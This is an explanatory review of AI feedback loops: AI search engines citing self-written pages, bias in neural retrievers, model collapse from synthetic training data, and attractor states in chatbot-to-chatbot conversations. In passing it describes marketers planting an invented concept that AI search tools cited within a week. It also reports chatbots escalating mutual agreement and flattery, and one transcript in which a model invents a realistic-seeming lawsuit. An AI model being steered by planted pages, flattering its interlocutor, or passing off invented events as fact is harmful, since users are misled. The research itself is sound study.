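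The model cited its own pages far more often than the others. In round 2, self-authored pages had a citation rate of 38.9%, compared with 9.4% for AI-written originals and 7.4% for human-written ones. Some of the gap reflects quality, since a page written to answer this exact question answers it more directly. But among pages that GPT-5.2 scored 5 out of 5 for directness, organisation and relevance, the rates were still 38.2% and 13.3%. After adjusting for eight quality scores, Druck and Smith estimate that self-authorship adds 26 percentage points to a page's citation rate and that AI authorship adds nothing.

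Druck and Smith suspect self-bias, a tendency of language models to favour their own output, but can't tell whether style or content attracts the citations. The explanation may be more mundane: the new article comes from an answer that drew on all the other references, so it summarises them, and the model can cite it for almost any sentence. One test, which Druck and Smith list as future work, is whether a model cites another model's summaries as often as its own. If it does, the problem is bigger than self-bias, because pages written with any one assistant would affect the answers of all of them.

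### Collapse without decoupling

Collapse is a loss of variety, which is different from decoupling. If every answer named the same ten streamers, and that list changed whenever audiences switched to other streamers, the answers would have collapsed but would still be coupled to human reality.

The simulations can't show which of these would happen, because they add no new human-written pages. A streamer who became famous during round 12 could not appear in the references. Druck and Smith left new pages out because simulating them would have meant choosing many more parameters. That is reasonable, but it builds the decoupling into their design. In the model given earlier, it sets the share of human input in each new round to zero. A more informative experiment would let the answers collapse, add one human-written page with fresh news, and see whether the answers changed. The page might be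 selected for its novelty, or dozens of near-identical articles might be selected instead.

The first round of each simulation also gives evidence about the live web, because its references were real pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited in January 2026. Few of the entity questions had collapsed in that round, so any feedback already under way had not yet made most answers uniform. It may still have narrowed them somewhat, since nobody knows how varied they would have been without AI-written references.

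Some convergence is desirable. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* points out that people who ask who won the 2024 Super Bowl or when a shop closes want the same correct answer. Druck and Smith left factual questions out for this reason. But decoupling could do the most harm on factual questions, and a measure of variety wouldn't detect it because the answers should all match anyway.

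Graphite also has a stake in the subject because it advises companies on how to appear in AI answers, and alarming results about those answers are good publicity. The paper describes its prompts and simulations in detail and makes its raw data available, so others can check the numbers. The choice of questions is harder to correct for. Most are entity questions, which interest Graphite's customers and tend to produce lists, where convergence is easy to see.

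### From pool to exposure to citation

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) of the South Korean search company NAVER studied an earlier part of the loop, where machine-written pages compete with human-written ones for a place in the search results. They took 1,000 questions with known answers from MS MARCO, a standard collection for training and testing search systems, and fetched ten web pages for each from Google. They treated these pages as the human-written pool, although the pages were recent enough that some probably contained AI text.

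The experiment imitated a content farm by having GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model, write 20 more pages per question. Each new page combined a random selection of the ten originals, and the model was told to act as a search-optimisation specialist and include distinctive keywords. One page joined the pool in each of 20 rounds, until two thirds of the pool was machine-written. A ranker then picked ten pages, and a model used them to answer the question and cited its sources.

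One of the two rankers tested was BM25, a decades-old formula that scores a page by how often it contains the query's words, giving rare words more weight. The other was a language model that rated relevance directly.

| Ranker | Pool share | Exposure share | Citation share | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| BM25 | 33% | 43% | 56% | 69.5% |
| BM25 | 50% | 68% | 77% | 69.1% |
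| BM25 | 67% | 81% | 87% | 67.7% |
| Language model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| Language model | 33% | 45% | 53% | 70.2% |
| Language model | 50% | 76% | 79% | 70.9% |
| Language model | 67% | 80% | 82% | 70.2% |

With BM25, AI-written pages made up 67% of the pool in the last round but got 81% of the places in the top ten and 87% of the citations.

Accuracy hardly changed because the machine-written pages were summaries of the human-written ones, so someone who monitored only accuracy would see no problem. A stronger model checked each page against the known answer and marked 67% of the summaries correct, compared with 52% of the originals. Presumably a summary that merges several pages is more likely to include the answer.

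The test also has a fixed answer key, so it can't detect decoupling. Suppose the museum from the earlier example does close on Mondays, and an assistant reads two human-written pages about it and eight machine-written digests of them, all correct. The museum then moves its closing day to Tuesday, and its staff update only the two human-written pages. With eight sources for Monday and two for Tuesday, the assistant may well answer Monday, and a benchmark with last year's answers would mark that correct.

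Yu and colleagues also tested lower-quality pages. One model wrote a clickbait draft without seeing the originals, and another replaced facts in it with plausible falsehoods. When these pages made up 67% of the pool, they filled 19% of BM25's top-ten places but received only 0.5% of the answering model's citations. Accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6%, though chance may explain part of this small drop. The language-model ranker excluded almost all of these pages, keeping their exposure share below 0.1%.

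So the two filters worked against falsehood but not against well-made repetition, which a content farm can produce cheaply by digesting human pages. But the result depends on how the pages were written. The generator had the originals' keywords and BM25 rewards keywords, so the digests' high ranking isn't surprising. On the live web, the human-written pages may be well optimised too. In He and Govindan's sample of Bing results, sites with mostly machine-generated prose ranked about the same as the others, which is hard to reconcile with amplification on this scale.

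### Do retrievers favour machine text?

Modern search engines supplement word counts with neural retrievers, which convert the query and each passage into lists of numbers and rank passages by how closely their numbers match the query's. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) reported in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* that these retrievers rank machine-written text above human-written text even when both mean the same thing, which they called source bias. If this bias held generally, human writing would fall further down the search results with each round of the loop, even if it were no worse.

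They had a language model rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts and 109,739 Wikipedia passages. Each rewrite should be as relevant to a question as its original, so an unbiased retriever would rank either version first equally often. They suggested that machine text contains less noise and is more predictable to a language model. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) developed the idea about predictability and argued that retrievers overrate text with low perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next word.

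Xion and Nejdl (2026) repeated the experiment in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* and got the same result with the same retrievers. On the scientific abstracts, a retriever called TAS-B ranked the human version of the right passage first for 20.0% of questions and the rewritten version first for 31.7%. But all the retrievers that Dai and colleagues had found to be biased had been trained on MS MARCO, which pairs search queries with passages that people marked as relevant.

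Xion and Nejdl therefore tested retrievers before and after that training. Before it, a retriever called Contriever ranked the human version first for 27.7% of the abstract questions and the rewrite first for 22.7%. After it, the preference reversed, to 24.0% for the human version and 31.0% for the rewrite. Other untrained retrievers favoured machine text on one collection and human text on the other. Their results also weakened the perplexity explanation, because perplexity measured with the retriever's own network agreed with relevance at a rate near chance.

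Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, reached much the same conclusion after testing 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine-written text on every dataset, although chance could explain 9 of those 70 results. General-purpose retrievers and those trained without labels gave mixed results.

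Huang and colleagues also offer an explanation for the bias. In MS MARCO, passages that people marked as relevant are more predictable than the rest and use slightly more specific words. Machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. A retriever trained to recognise relevant passages can therefore learn to treat this style as a sign of relevance, including in machine text. The direct link between predictability and ranking was very weak in their data (correlations between −0.02 and −0.03), so these two features can explain only part of the bias. Two fixes based on this explanation did reduce the bias. One chose training examples so that relevant and irrelevant passages matched in style, and the other removed the part of the retriever's numerical representations that encodes the style.

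The size of the bias also matters. The scores Huang and colleagues report for DRAGON, one of the five, average about −0.10 on a scale where −1 means machine text fills all of the top five places and +1 means human text does. That gives machine text about 55% of the top five, weighted by position, when the pool has equal numbers of each. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, machine text made up 50% of the pool but got 68% of the exposure with BM25, which uses no neural network, so most of the amplification there must come from what the pages contained.

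The later stages of the loop show no general preference for AI-written text either. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro as a judge of relevance and found no strong bias towards documents that a language model had rewritten. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* told three models who had written each source. The models could then favour sources labelled as human, and the labels changed attribution quality by 3 to 18%. This doesn't contradict Druck and Smith, whose references had no such labels. Pages on the open web rarely have reliable authorship labels.

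The 2023 claim that neural retrievers are biased towards machine text was therefore too broad. A popular way of training them creates the bias, and developers can reduce it. Outsiders don't know which retrievers the large AI search engines use, so they can't say how much of the bias remains in those products.

### What live AI search cites

Druck and Smith also checked how many of the pages ChatGPT cited for their questions were AI-written. The share was 38.9% in January 2026 (coincidentally the same as the citation rate above) and 42.7% in June. The June share was 45.8% for entity questions and 27.5% for editorial ones.

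In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) found much lower figures. They put 712 real user questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines through their ordinary websites. About 16% of the 19,154 cited pages whose text they could extract were AI-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

For ChatGPT, one estimate is nearly six times the other. Part of the gap comes from the detectors and how their results were counted. Graphite used GPTZero and counted mixed text as AI-written, while Allaham and Diakopoulos used Pangram and excluded pages it labelled only "possibly AI". They treat their figure as a lower bound because Pangram missed 31% of a sample of articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, but allowing for that would raise ChatGPT's share only to about 11%.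 Differences in the questions asked probably explain more of the gap. Questions about vaccines lead to government sites and Wikipedia, which were among the most cited sources in the study, while requests for the best software for a task lead to pages from companies that sell it.

Almost all the AI-written pages came from obscure sites. The 25 most-cited domains supplied 24% of all citations but only 3% of the AI-written pages. Machine text is also rarer on central sites in the web as a whole. Together, these patterns suggest that AI search is safest on questions that a few established sites already cover.

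Neither study shows whether live AI search amplifies machine text, because neither measured how much of the text available for the same questions was AI-written. Graphite's 42.7% is higher than the quarter of all web pages that contain AI text, but lower than the half of new articles that AI writes. *AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing*, from the search-marketing software company Ahrefs, classified 8.6% of the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews as purely human, compared with 25.8% of 900,000 new web pages. The cited pages include older ones, which should be more human-written, so matching the two groups by age might widen the gap. But the pages Google cites also tend to be professionally produced, and professionals may use AI more than hobbyists do, so Google could end up with more AI text even if it picked pages for their quality alone.

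People's own words enter AI search partly through social media. Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI cites social media 52% more, ChatGPT 44% less*, reports data from the marketing firm Semrush showing that Google's AI Overviews cite YouTube more than any other social site, while ChatGPT cites Reddit most. Changes as large as those in the headline suggest that the amount of human input in AI search depends heavily on a few companies, which can change it quickly and without telling anyone.

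Researchers can't easily track such choices. Querying a model through its API, the interface for automated access, is cheaper than scraping the product people use, but it may return different sources. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds*, describes a test in which the API cited the same sites as ChatGPT more often than it cited the same pages. Druck and Smith's simulations differ even more from the product because they combine the API with their own search program. They show what a model does when given self-authored pages, but not how often ChatGPT's real search would supply such pages.

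### Pages written to be cited

Marketers have noticed that a mention in an AI answer can be worth more than a high place in a list of links. Writing pages to win such mentions is called generative engine optimisation, or GEO. According to Axios, companies post rankings on their own websites that favour their own products, or pay large numbers of Reddit users to write about those products. Paying Reddit users weakens the case for treating Reddit as human input, because the posts, though typed by people, promote what the company wants to sell.

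*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a test in which researchers invented a concept and posted about it on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week. The researchers' posts on other topics mostly had no such effect. One likely reason is that no other page mentioned the invented concept, so the retriever had nothing else to return. So getting a page into AI answers can take little effort and no more than a week, at least on subjects that nobody else has written about.

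GEO might also keep some loops from settling. Owners whose restaurants drop out of every answer about the best places to eat in San Francisco have a reason to publish something that gets them back in. The simulations don't include this incentive. Answers to commercial questions may be more likely to keep changing with marketing budgets. They would reflect what sellers want, and only loosely what diners think. There is no similar incentive to correct answers about non-commercial subjects such as medieval farming.

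Search companies do try to stop pages from manipulating their results. In the 1990s and 2000s, marketers filled pages with popular search terms, sometimes in text that only Google's crawler would see, and Google learned to demote them. Its current policy against "scaled content abuse" keeps pages designed to manipulate its results out of the top places. When Axios asked the AI companies about Graphite's simulations, OpenAI said it was "constantly refining" its search indexing, its ranking and the behaviour of its models, and Anthropic said it was always improving its methods. In the replies Axios quotes, neither company says whether it tries to keep a model from retrieving pages based on that model's own answers.

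Druck and Smith suggest filtering AI-written pages out of the results, removing near-duplicates, or training models to give more varied answers, but they haven't tested any of these. A filter would have to be very accurate, because a single self-authored page can be enough to start a collapse. It would also remove useful pages, such as the cheesemaker's own account of her cheese after a chatbot tidied the grammar. Removing near-duplicates seems more promising for digests, since it doesn't require guessing who wrote them. But ten pages may agree because they share a source or because ten people independently found the same thing, and the text alone often won't show which.

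No detector would help when a writer asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article by hand, because the model chose the films but a person wrote every sentence. Before ChatGPT, as Druck and Smith point out, writers used Google's top results in much the same way, though turning those results into an article took longer.

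## Models trained on the output of earlier models

Developers train language models largely on crawled web pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of those pages now contain AI text, so each new model learns partly from the output of older ones. Over many generations, this can cause model collapse, which reduces models' accuracy and variety. Whatever a model fails to learn in training stays missing until someone trains another model, whereas a machine-written page can drop out of a search index.

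### How retraining loses information

Druck and Smith illustrate the cause with a die. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times, never gets a 2, which happens about 16% of the time, and then reweights the die so that each face's probability matches its share of the ten rolls. The 2 now has probability zero and can never come up again. If the 4 came up once, its probability is now 10%, and there is a 35% chance that it won't come up in the next ten rolls and will be lost as well. Repeating this process produces a die that always lands on the same face, on average in fewer than 20 rounds.

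The procedure doesn't favour any face, so the loss comes entirely from sampling error, the difference between a finite sample and its source. Rare things are lost first. For example, a fact that appears in one sentence out of a million has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of a million sentences. Larger samples slow the loss.

Fitting error occurs when a model can't reproduce the pattern in its data, however much data it has. For example, a single bell curve fitted to the heights of equal numbers of teachers and six-year-olds peaks between the two groups, at a height that almost nobody has. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar case to show that some fitting errors happen only once, because a second bell curve fits samples from the first one very well. Other fitting errors, such as those from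 the training procedure, can recur in every generation.

They also proved that repeatedly fitting a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous curve shrinks its width to zero with probability 1. The centre also wanders, so the expected squared distance from the original data grows without limit. The wandering is closer to decoupling than the shrinking is, because the centre's movements have nothing to do with the original data.

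### The founding experiment

In their main experiment, published in Nature, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They first trained it further on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on unseen articles from 115 to 34. They then cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and had the model continue each block for another 64. They trained the next model on these continuations, repeated the process for nine generations, and ran the whole experiment five times.

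When later generations of models trained on none of the original text, perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance degraded only slightly. The generated text became more predictable overall, but it also began to include passages that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Penalising repetition made the results worse, doubling the perplexity.

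Some details of the design made collapse more likely than it would be in practice. The model was tiny, and it wrote with beam search, which searches for highly probable continuations and so narrows the text even before any retraining. Other details made collapse less likely. The original articles supplied the prompts, and the team used them to choose the best version of each model, so some human input entered the loop even when the training data contained no original text.

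Martínez, Hernández and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding the Interplay of Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Internet*, trained nine generations of image generators, each only on pictures from the one before. On some collections the pictures kept getting worse, while on others they worsened at first and then stabilised. With handwritten digits, the outcome depended on a setting that controls how closely each picture must match its intended digit. At a high setting the digits stayed legible but began to look alike, and at a very low one some pictures no longer showed any digit.

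### Replacing human data or adding to it

In the harsher version of the Nature experiment, each generation's data replaced the last. On the web, however, old pages mostly stay online when new ones appear. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore compared replacing data with accumulating it. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model generated a new collection of the same size. They then trained the next model from scratch, either on the new collection alone or on the original stories and every collection generated so far.

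With replacement, the error on unseen stories rose in every setup, and by the eighth round one model was writing about "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". With accumulation, the error stayed level or fell. Accumulation also gives later models more data, but that isn't the whole explanation. When the team enlarged the replacement collections to match, the models still got worse, only more slowly. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the "real" data in this experiment was itself machine-made.)

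The team also proved a result for linear regression. Suppose a model predicts the rent of a flat as a weighted sum of d features, such as floor area, after seeing T flats whose rents include random noise of variance σ². The next model sees the same flats, but with rents that the first model predicted plus fresh noise. After n rounds, the expected squared error is

replacement: n × σ²d/(T − d − 1)

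accumulation: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × σ²d/(T − d − 1).

The sum in the second line never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. It stays small because the data from round i makes up only 1/i of the pool when it is added, so its noise shifts the weights by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. In an intermediate case, each round discards the old data but generates a larger synthetic set. The table gives the error in each case as a multiple of the first model's error.

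| Rounds | Replacement, same size | Replacement, growing size | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.64 |

The proof assumes that rents are a weighted sum of the features, that the noise is purely random, and that every round adds the same amount of data. Real models satisfy none of these assumptions exactly. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), Barzilai and Shamir showed that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own experiment with pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly under accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared.

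A bigger limitation for decoupling is that no human data enters after the first round, and error is always measured against the original rents. If real rents rose by a fifth in round five, every dataset in the pool would still describe the old rents, and so would every later model. The loop never collapses, yet by the definition given earlier it is decoupled from the start. On the real web, people keep adding new pages, so later models can learn about changes, though the existing pages dilute the new information.

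### Small shares and several meanings

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a gloomier conclusion, that synthetic data making up as little as 1% of the training set can cause collapse. They too analysed linear regression, but with a single round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic data. When there are many more data points than features, the test error is roughly

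σ²d/n + p²c².

Here n is the total number of data points, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how far the synthetic data's underlying rule is from the true one. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error levels off at p²c².

If d = 100 and σ² and c² are both 1, making 1% of 10,000 data points synthetic raises the error only slightly, from 0.0100 to 0.0101. With 100 million points, the same share raises it from 0.000001 to 0.000101, about a hundredfold. So "collapse" here means that extra data stops helping, not that the model starts producing nonsense about jackrabbits. The result also assumes that c² stays fixed as the dataset grows. If the models that write the synthetic data keep improving, c² falls and so does the error floor. Dohmatob and colleagues found a similar slowdown in small language models trained on children's stories, where even moderate amounts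 of good synthetic text delayed the gains from more data.

The two theories conflict less than their titles suggest. Under accumulation, the error levels off at 1.64 times its first value, however much synthetic data is added. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count this as avoiding collapse because the error has a limit. By Dohmatob and colleagues' standard, it looks like collapse because more data no longer helps.

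Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse across 28 papers. Three define it as a rise in error on real data, which can be any rise, a catastrophic rise or a rise without limit. Four define it as a change in the output, which loses variety, drops rare cases, loses or blurs together distinct groups, or includes things absent from the original data. The last defines it as a change in how quickly extra data reduces error. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called that collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed after looking at the same graph.

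Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic collapse is unlikely in practice because developers keep their old data, collect more and filter it better. They do consider the loss of rare material a real threat. Two of them also worked on the accumulation paper, so they aren't neutral, though anyone can check their count of definitions. Their argument about timing is less convincing. If a model is just a table of frequencies, like the die, the time to total collapse grows in proportion to the sample size, and they calculate that with web-scale data people could train trillions of models before noticing anything. That calculation leaves out fitting error, and rare items would disappear long before total collapse.

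Researchers also haven't settled how much human data is enough. In the Nature experiment, 10% human data prevented most of the damage over nine generations, but *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small, fixed shares don't stop collapse and that more is needed than earlier work implied.

### Checkers as a source of outside information

Many developers train on synthetic data deliberately, and it often improves their models, probably mainly because they rarely use it raw. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of maths problem 30% of the time. If it trains on all its own attempts, about 30% of the examples are correct, and on average it learns nothing new. If a program outside the model first checks the answers and discards the wrong ones, the model trains only on correct examples.

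In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small generator of handwritten digits on 500 real images, then retrained it on its own output for 40 rounds. The digits degenerated when that output was unfiltered, but with filtering they became about as sharp as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images.

They also worked out what happens to such a loop in the long run. In the rent example, an estate agent might reject any synthetic rent that looks too far off. This removes a lot of noise, so the model improves at first. But if the agent believes that rents are 5% higher than they are, the model's estimates eventually converge on the agent's belief. A stricter agent changes how fast this happens but not the final estimates. Early gains therefore level off, and may reverse, unless the checker is unbiased.

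*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) shows that in linear regression, stricter checking isn't always better, even when the checker knows the exact truth. A strict filter leaves fewer examples, and the model may learn little from them because it already gets most of them right. Adding some randomness to the model's answers can help because more of them then differ from what it already predicts. Still, Sheen and Zhou cite studies in which a verified synthetic dataset worked better than the full human-written one.

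When a model's outputs are checked before being used for further training, the checker determines what the loop stays coupled to. A proof checker ties it to logic. A test suite ties it to what a programmer decided the software should do, and the programmer can change the tests if users want something else. Human ratings tie it to the raters' tastes, but may reduce variety. Yi and colleagues cite work by Ferbach and colleagues in which repeatedly training a model on the outputs people prefer drives it towards producing only the highest-scoring outputs. Such a model would have collapsed in the sense of losing variety, but would still closely follow what people want.

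Checking has two limits. A filter can only remove data, so it could not bring back the 2 on the die. And many ordinary facts, such as this month's rents on a particular street, have no easy automatic check, so somebody has to go and find out.

### Loops among several models

Most of this research follows a single model, whereas the web contains text from many. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent models as points in a network, with an arrow from each model to any model that trains on its output. They prove that a model collapses if no chain of arrows reaches it from a stable source (one that never changes, such as a fixed supply of human data), or if it learns, even indirectly, from another model that no such chain reaches. Otherwise it doesn't collapse, even if it trains only on synthetic data.

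For example, suppose three companies train their customer-service models only on one another's output, while a fourth uses 90% human text and 10% output from one of the three. All four models eventually collapse, including the one trained mostly on human text. Collapse here means that a model's error grows without limit relative to what it would have been with the same amount of human data. In linear regression, however, the fourth model takes on only about a hundredth of its neighbour's squared error, so serious damage could take very many rounds. The theorem also counts a frozen old model as a stable source, so, like the accumulation result, it guarantees stability but not that the models receive any new information.

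Using more models can also help. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. In each of ten rounds, they pooled the models' output, shuffled it and shared it out again. A single model did best at first because it saw all the original text, but it deteriorated quickly. Averaged over all ten rounds, four models did best. The group of 16 began badly because each model had so little data, but it improved over time. The number of models mattered more than whether the researchers mixed in 10% original text each round.

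Hodel and West suggest that different models correct one another's errors. The models they studied differed only in their training data. Today's large commercial models may be more alike than they appear, since they train on much the same web and, as Hodel and West note, produce broadly similar output. If so, having models from many companies protects less against errors than their number implies.

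### What developers do with web data

According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the standard advice is to keep real human writing in the training data. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading labs already hold large collections of web text from before AI writing was common. They also believe it is common practice for labs to filter web pages more carefully over time, but the labs disclose little about their current methods.

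A quality filter that removes gibberish and spam will still keep fluent machine-written summaries, as the search rankers in Yu and colleagues' experiment did. Removing machine text specifically would require a detector, and inexpensive detectors miss much of what recent models write. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic text in training data, notes that earlier research on collapse offers no procedure for judging an unlabelled collection. Developers can more easily track and check synthetic data they generate themselves.

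None of these studies reports a deployed model that has collapsed in this way. Models have kept improving while AI text spread across the web, which is evidence against the catastrophic versions of the prediction. But a model can improve on average while losing obscure facts, minority dialects or unusual opinions. Researchers could test for such losses by training two otherwise identical models, one on web pages from before 2022 and one on the same amount of recent text, and asking both about obscure facts that were online before 2022.

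## Chatbots left to talk to each other

Two chatbots replying to each other complete a loop with every message, whereas a loop that runs through training takes months because somebody has to gather the data and train a new model. After the opening instructions no person adds anything, so the conversation is decoupled by design, and no outside event can change the next message. The models still carry what they learned from human writing, but that stays fixed while they talk. These experiments therefore show what a conversation turns into without outside input, and give some hints about what would stop that, but they can't show whether loops become decoupled in the first place.

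In the basic method, a researcher starts two copies of a model, gives both an open-ended instruction, and relays a few dozen messages between them. To compare many transcripts, researchers often convert each message into a list of numbers, as neural retrievers do, so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists. Each conversation then traces a path through a space with several hundred dimensions, and researchers can check whether paths that start far apart end up close together. If they do, the conversations have reached an attractor state, a topic or style towards which conversations drift from many different starting points. The term comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, in which the bottom of a bowl is an attractor for a marble released anywhere inside it.

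### The spiritual bliss state

The first prominent observation came from Anthropic's 2025 system card (a developer's report on how it tested a model) for its Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 models. Anthropic connected two copies of Opus 4 with instructions such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the copies quickly began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and went on to write spiritual poetry, Sanskrit, emoji and blank messages. By 30 turns, most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity. Near the end of one, a copy wrote a folded-hands emoji and the word "Silence", and the other replied "Perfect stillness". Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it had not trained the model to behave this way.

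According to the system card, "consciousness" appeared in all 200 of the 30-turn conversations, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in 199. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who set up the conversations recalls "one surreal night" of reading them and finding that basically all had followed the same path.

Later accounts have overstated how uniform the result was. According to a forum post, *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, about 100% of conversations reach the bliss state. Anthropic reported that 90–100% of conversations turned to the topic of consciousness, but said only that "most" reached the spiritual ending.

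Anthropic gave firmer numbers in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several Claude models. It now described the bliss ending as long runs of affirmations in capitals, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, and found it in 32% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1. This ending had disappeared by the 4.5 generation, but conversations got stuck in other ways instead.

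| Model | Ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to end the conversation | 55% |

The topics changed too. Consciousness was the main subject in 72% of Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on its uncertainty about its own experience.

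### Which other models drift, and where to

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran the experiment on models from several developers. Each conversation had 60 messages, 30 from each copy, and most began with "Hello!". Another model assigned the transcripts to one of six phases, the last two of which counted as spiritual bliss. Qwen3 235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached those two phases within the first half of the conversation and stayed in them. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't reach either.

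The result for Sonnet 4.5 seems to contradict Anthropic's finding of no bliss endings from the 4.5 generation onwards. Different definitions of a bliss ending probably explain much of the discrepancy. One Sonnet 4.5 conversation ended with lines such as "In profound gratitude and peaceful silence", which is spiritual but has none of the capitals or infinity symbols in Anthropic's description. The instructions also differed. Lopez-Sola and colleagues invited the models to explore any direction "that calls to you", which already sounds slightly spiritual.

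A conversation could avoid bliss and still lose touch with reality. In one Grok 4.3 transcript, the copies followed what looks like an invented lawsuit about a flood, with hearing dates, a dismissal and a numbered appeal. Near the end, message after message began with "Let's stay inside the flood docket". The transcript reads much more like news than the spiritual poetry does, so someone who found an excerpt online might well believe it.

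Conversations that all open with "Hello!" could end alike because of that shared opening. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, by Ko and Geiping (2026), is a better test because it starts from 20 different topics, from the death penalty to Pokémon GO. Two copies of a model debated each topic for 20 turns, one arguing for and the other against. Ko and Geiping turned each message into 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic, so the remainder reflected style and approach more than subject.

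They concluded that each model's debates end in a region of their own. Part of their evidence is a separation score, which came out above one for every model. To get it, they took the average squared distance between model A's final messages and those of the nearest other model, B, and divided it by the spread of A's own final messages. The trouble is that this score can't fall below one. If W_A and W_B are the two spreads (average squared distances from each group's centre) and D is the distance between the centres, the average squared distance between the groups always equals W_A + W_B + D². The score is therefore

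1 + (W_B + D²)/W_A,

which is above one even when the two centres coincide. For Nemotron, which had the lowest score at 1.50, the published figures put the nearest other centre about 0.34 away, while Nemotron's own final messages typically lay about 0.61 from their centre.

Other evidence in the study supports a weaker version of the claim. Repeated runs of the same debate ended in similar places, and different models' conversations still separated from one another when both copies had neutral roles. Ko and Geiping grouped the final messages by model and by topic, and used a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure how well the messages fit each grouping. The score was 0.066 for model and −0.032 for topic, so the endings depended more on the model than on the topic, but each model's endings covered a broad region that overlapped with those of other models. For five of the eight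 models, conversations on different topics ended further apart than they began.

### Why conversations drift

One explanation is that chatbots tend to go along with whoever they are talking to, so two chatbots keep agreeing with each other. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares this to having an AI copy a picture over and over until it becomes a caricature. A bias that hardly shows in one copy builds up over many. If each reply were 10% more effusive than the last message, the thirtieth reply would be about 17 times as effusive as the opening message.

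Ko and Geiping's debates fit this in part. A model scored each message from −1 (rejecting the previous message) to 1 (endorsing it), and the average rose from 0.279 in the first few turns to 0.688 in the last few. In a debate about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite ended up calling each other's commitment inspiring. But opinions generally didn't become more extreme, as they should have if conversations simply amplified whatever was there at the start. Models without an assigned side settled at a steady level of support for the proposal, and in debates between different models, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral. Agreement may explain why chatbots don't change the subject, but it doesn't explain why so many conversations end in cosmic unity rather than some other topic.

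How these conversations end may depend on the persona that a developer trains into a model. Ko and Geiping discuss an argument that this training leaves the "assistant" an underspecified character, so with no human to respond to, the model falls back on whatever its training reinforced most. The best evidence that persona matters is Anthropic's comparison of its own models, in which the same set-up led to different endings after each round of training. Average emoji use ranged from 1,306 per conversation for Opus 4.1 to 0.2 for Opus 4.5. However, successive models differ in more than persona, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

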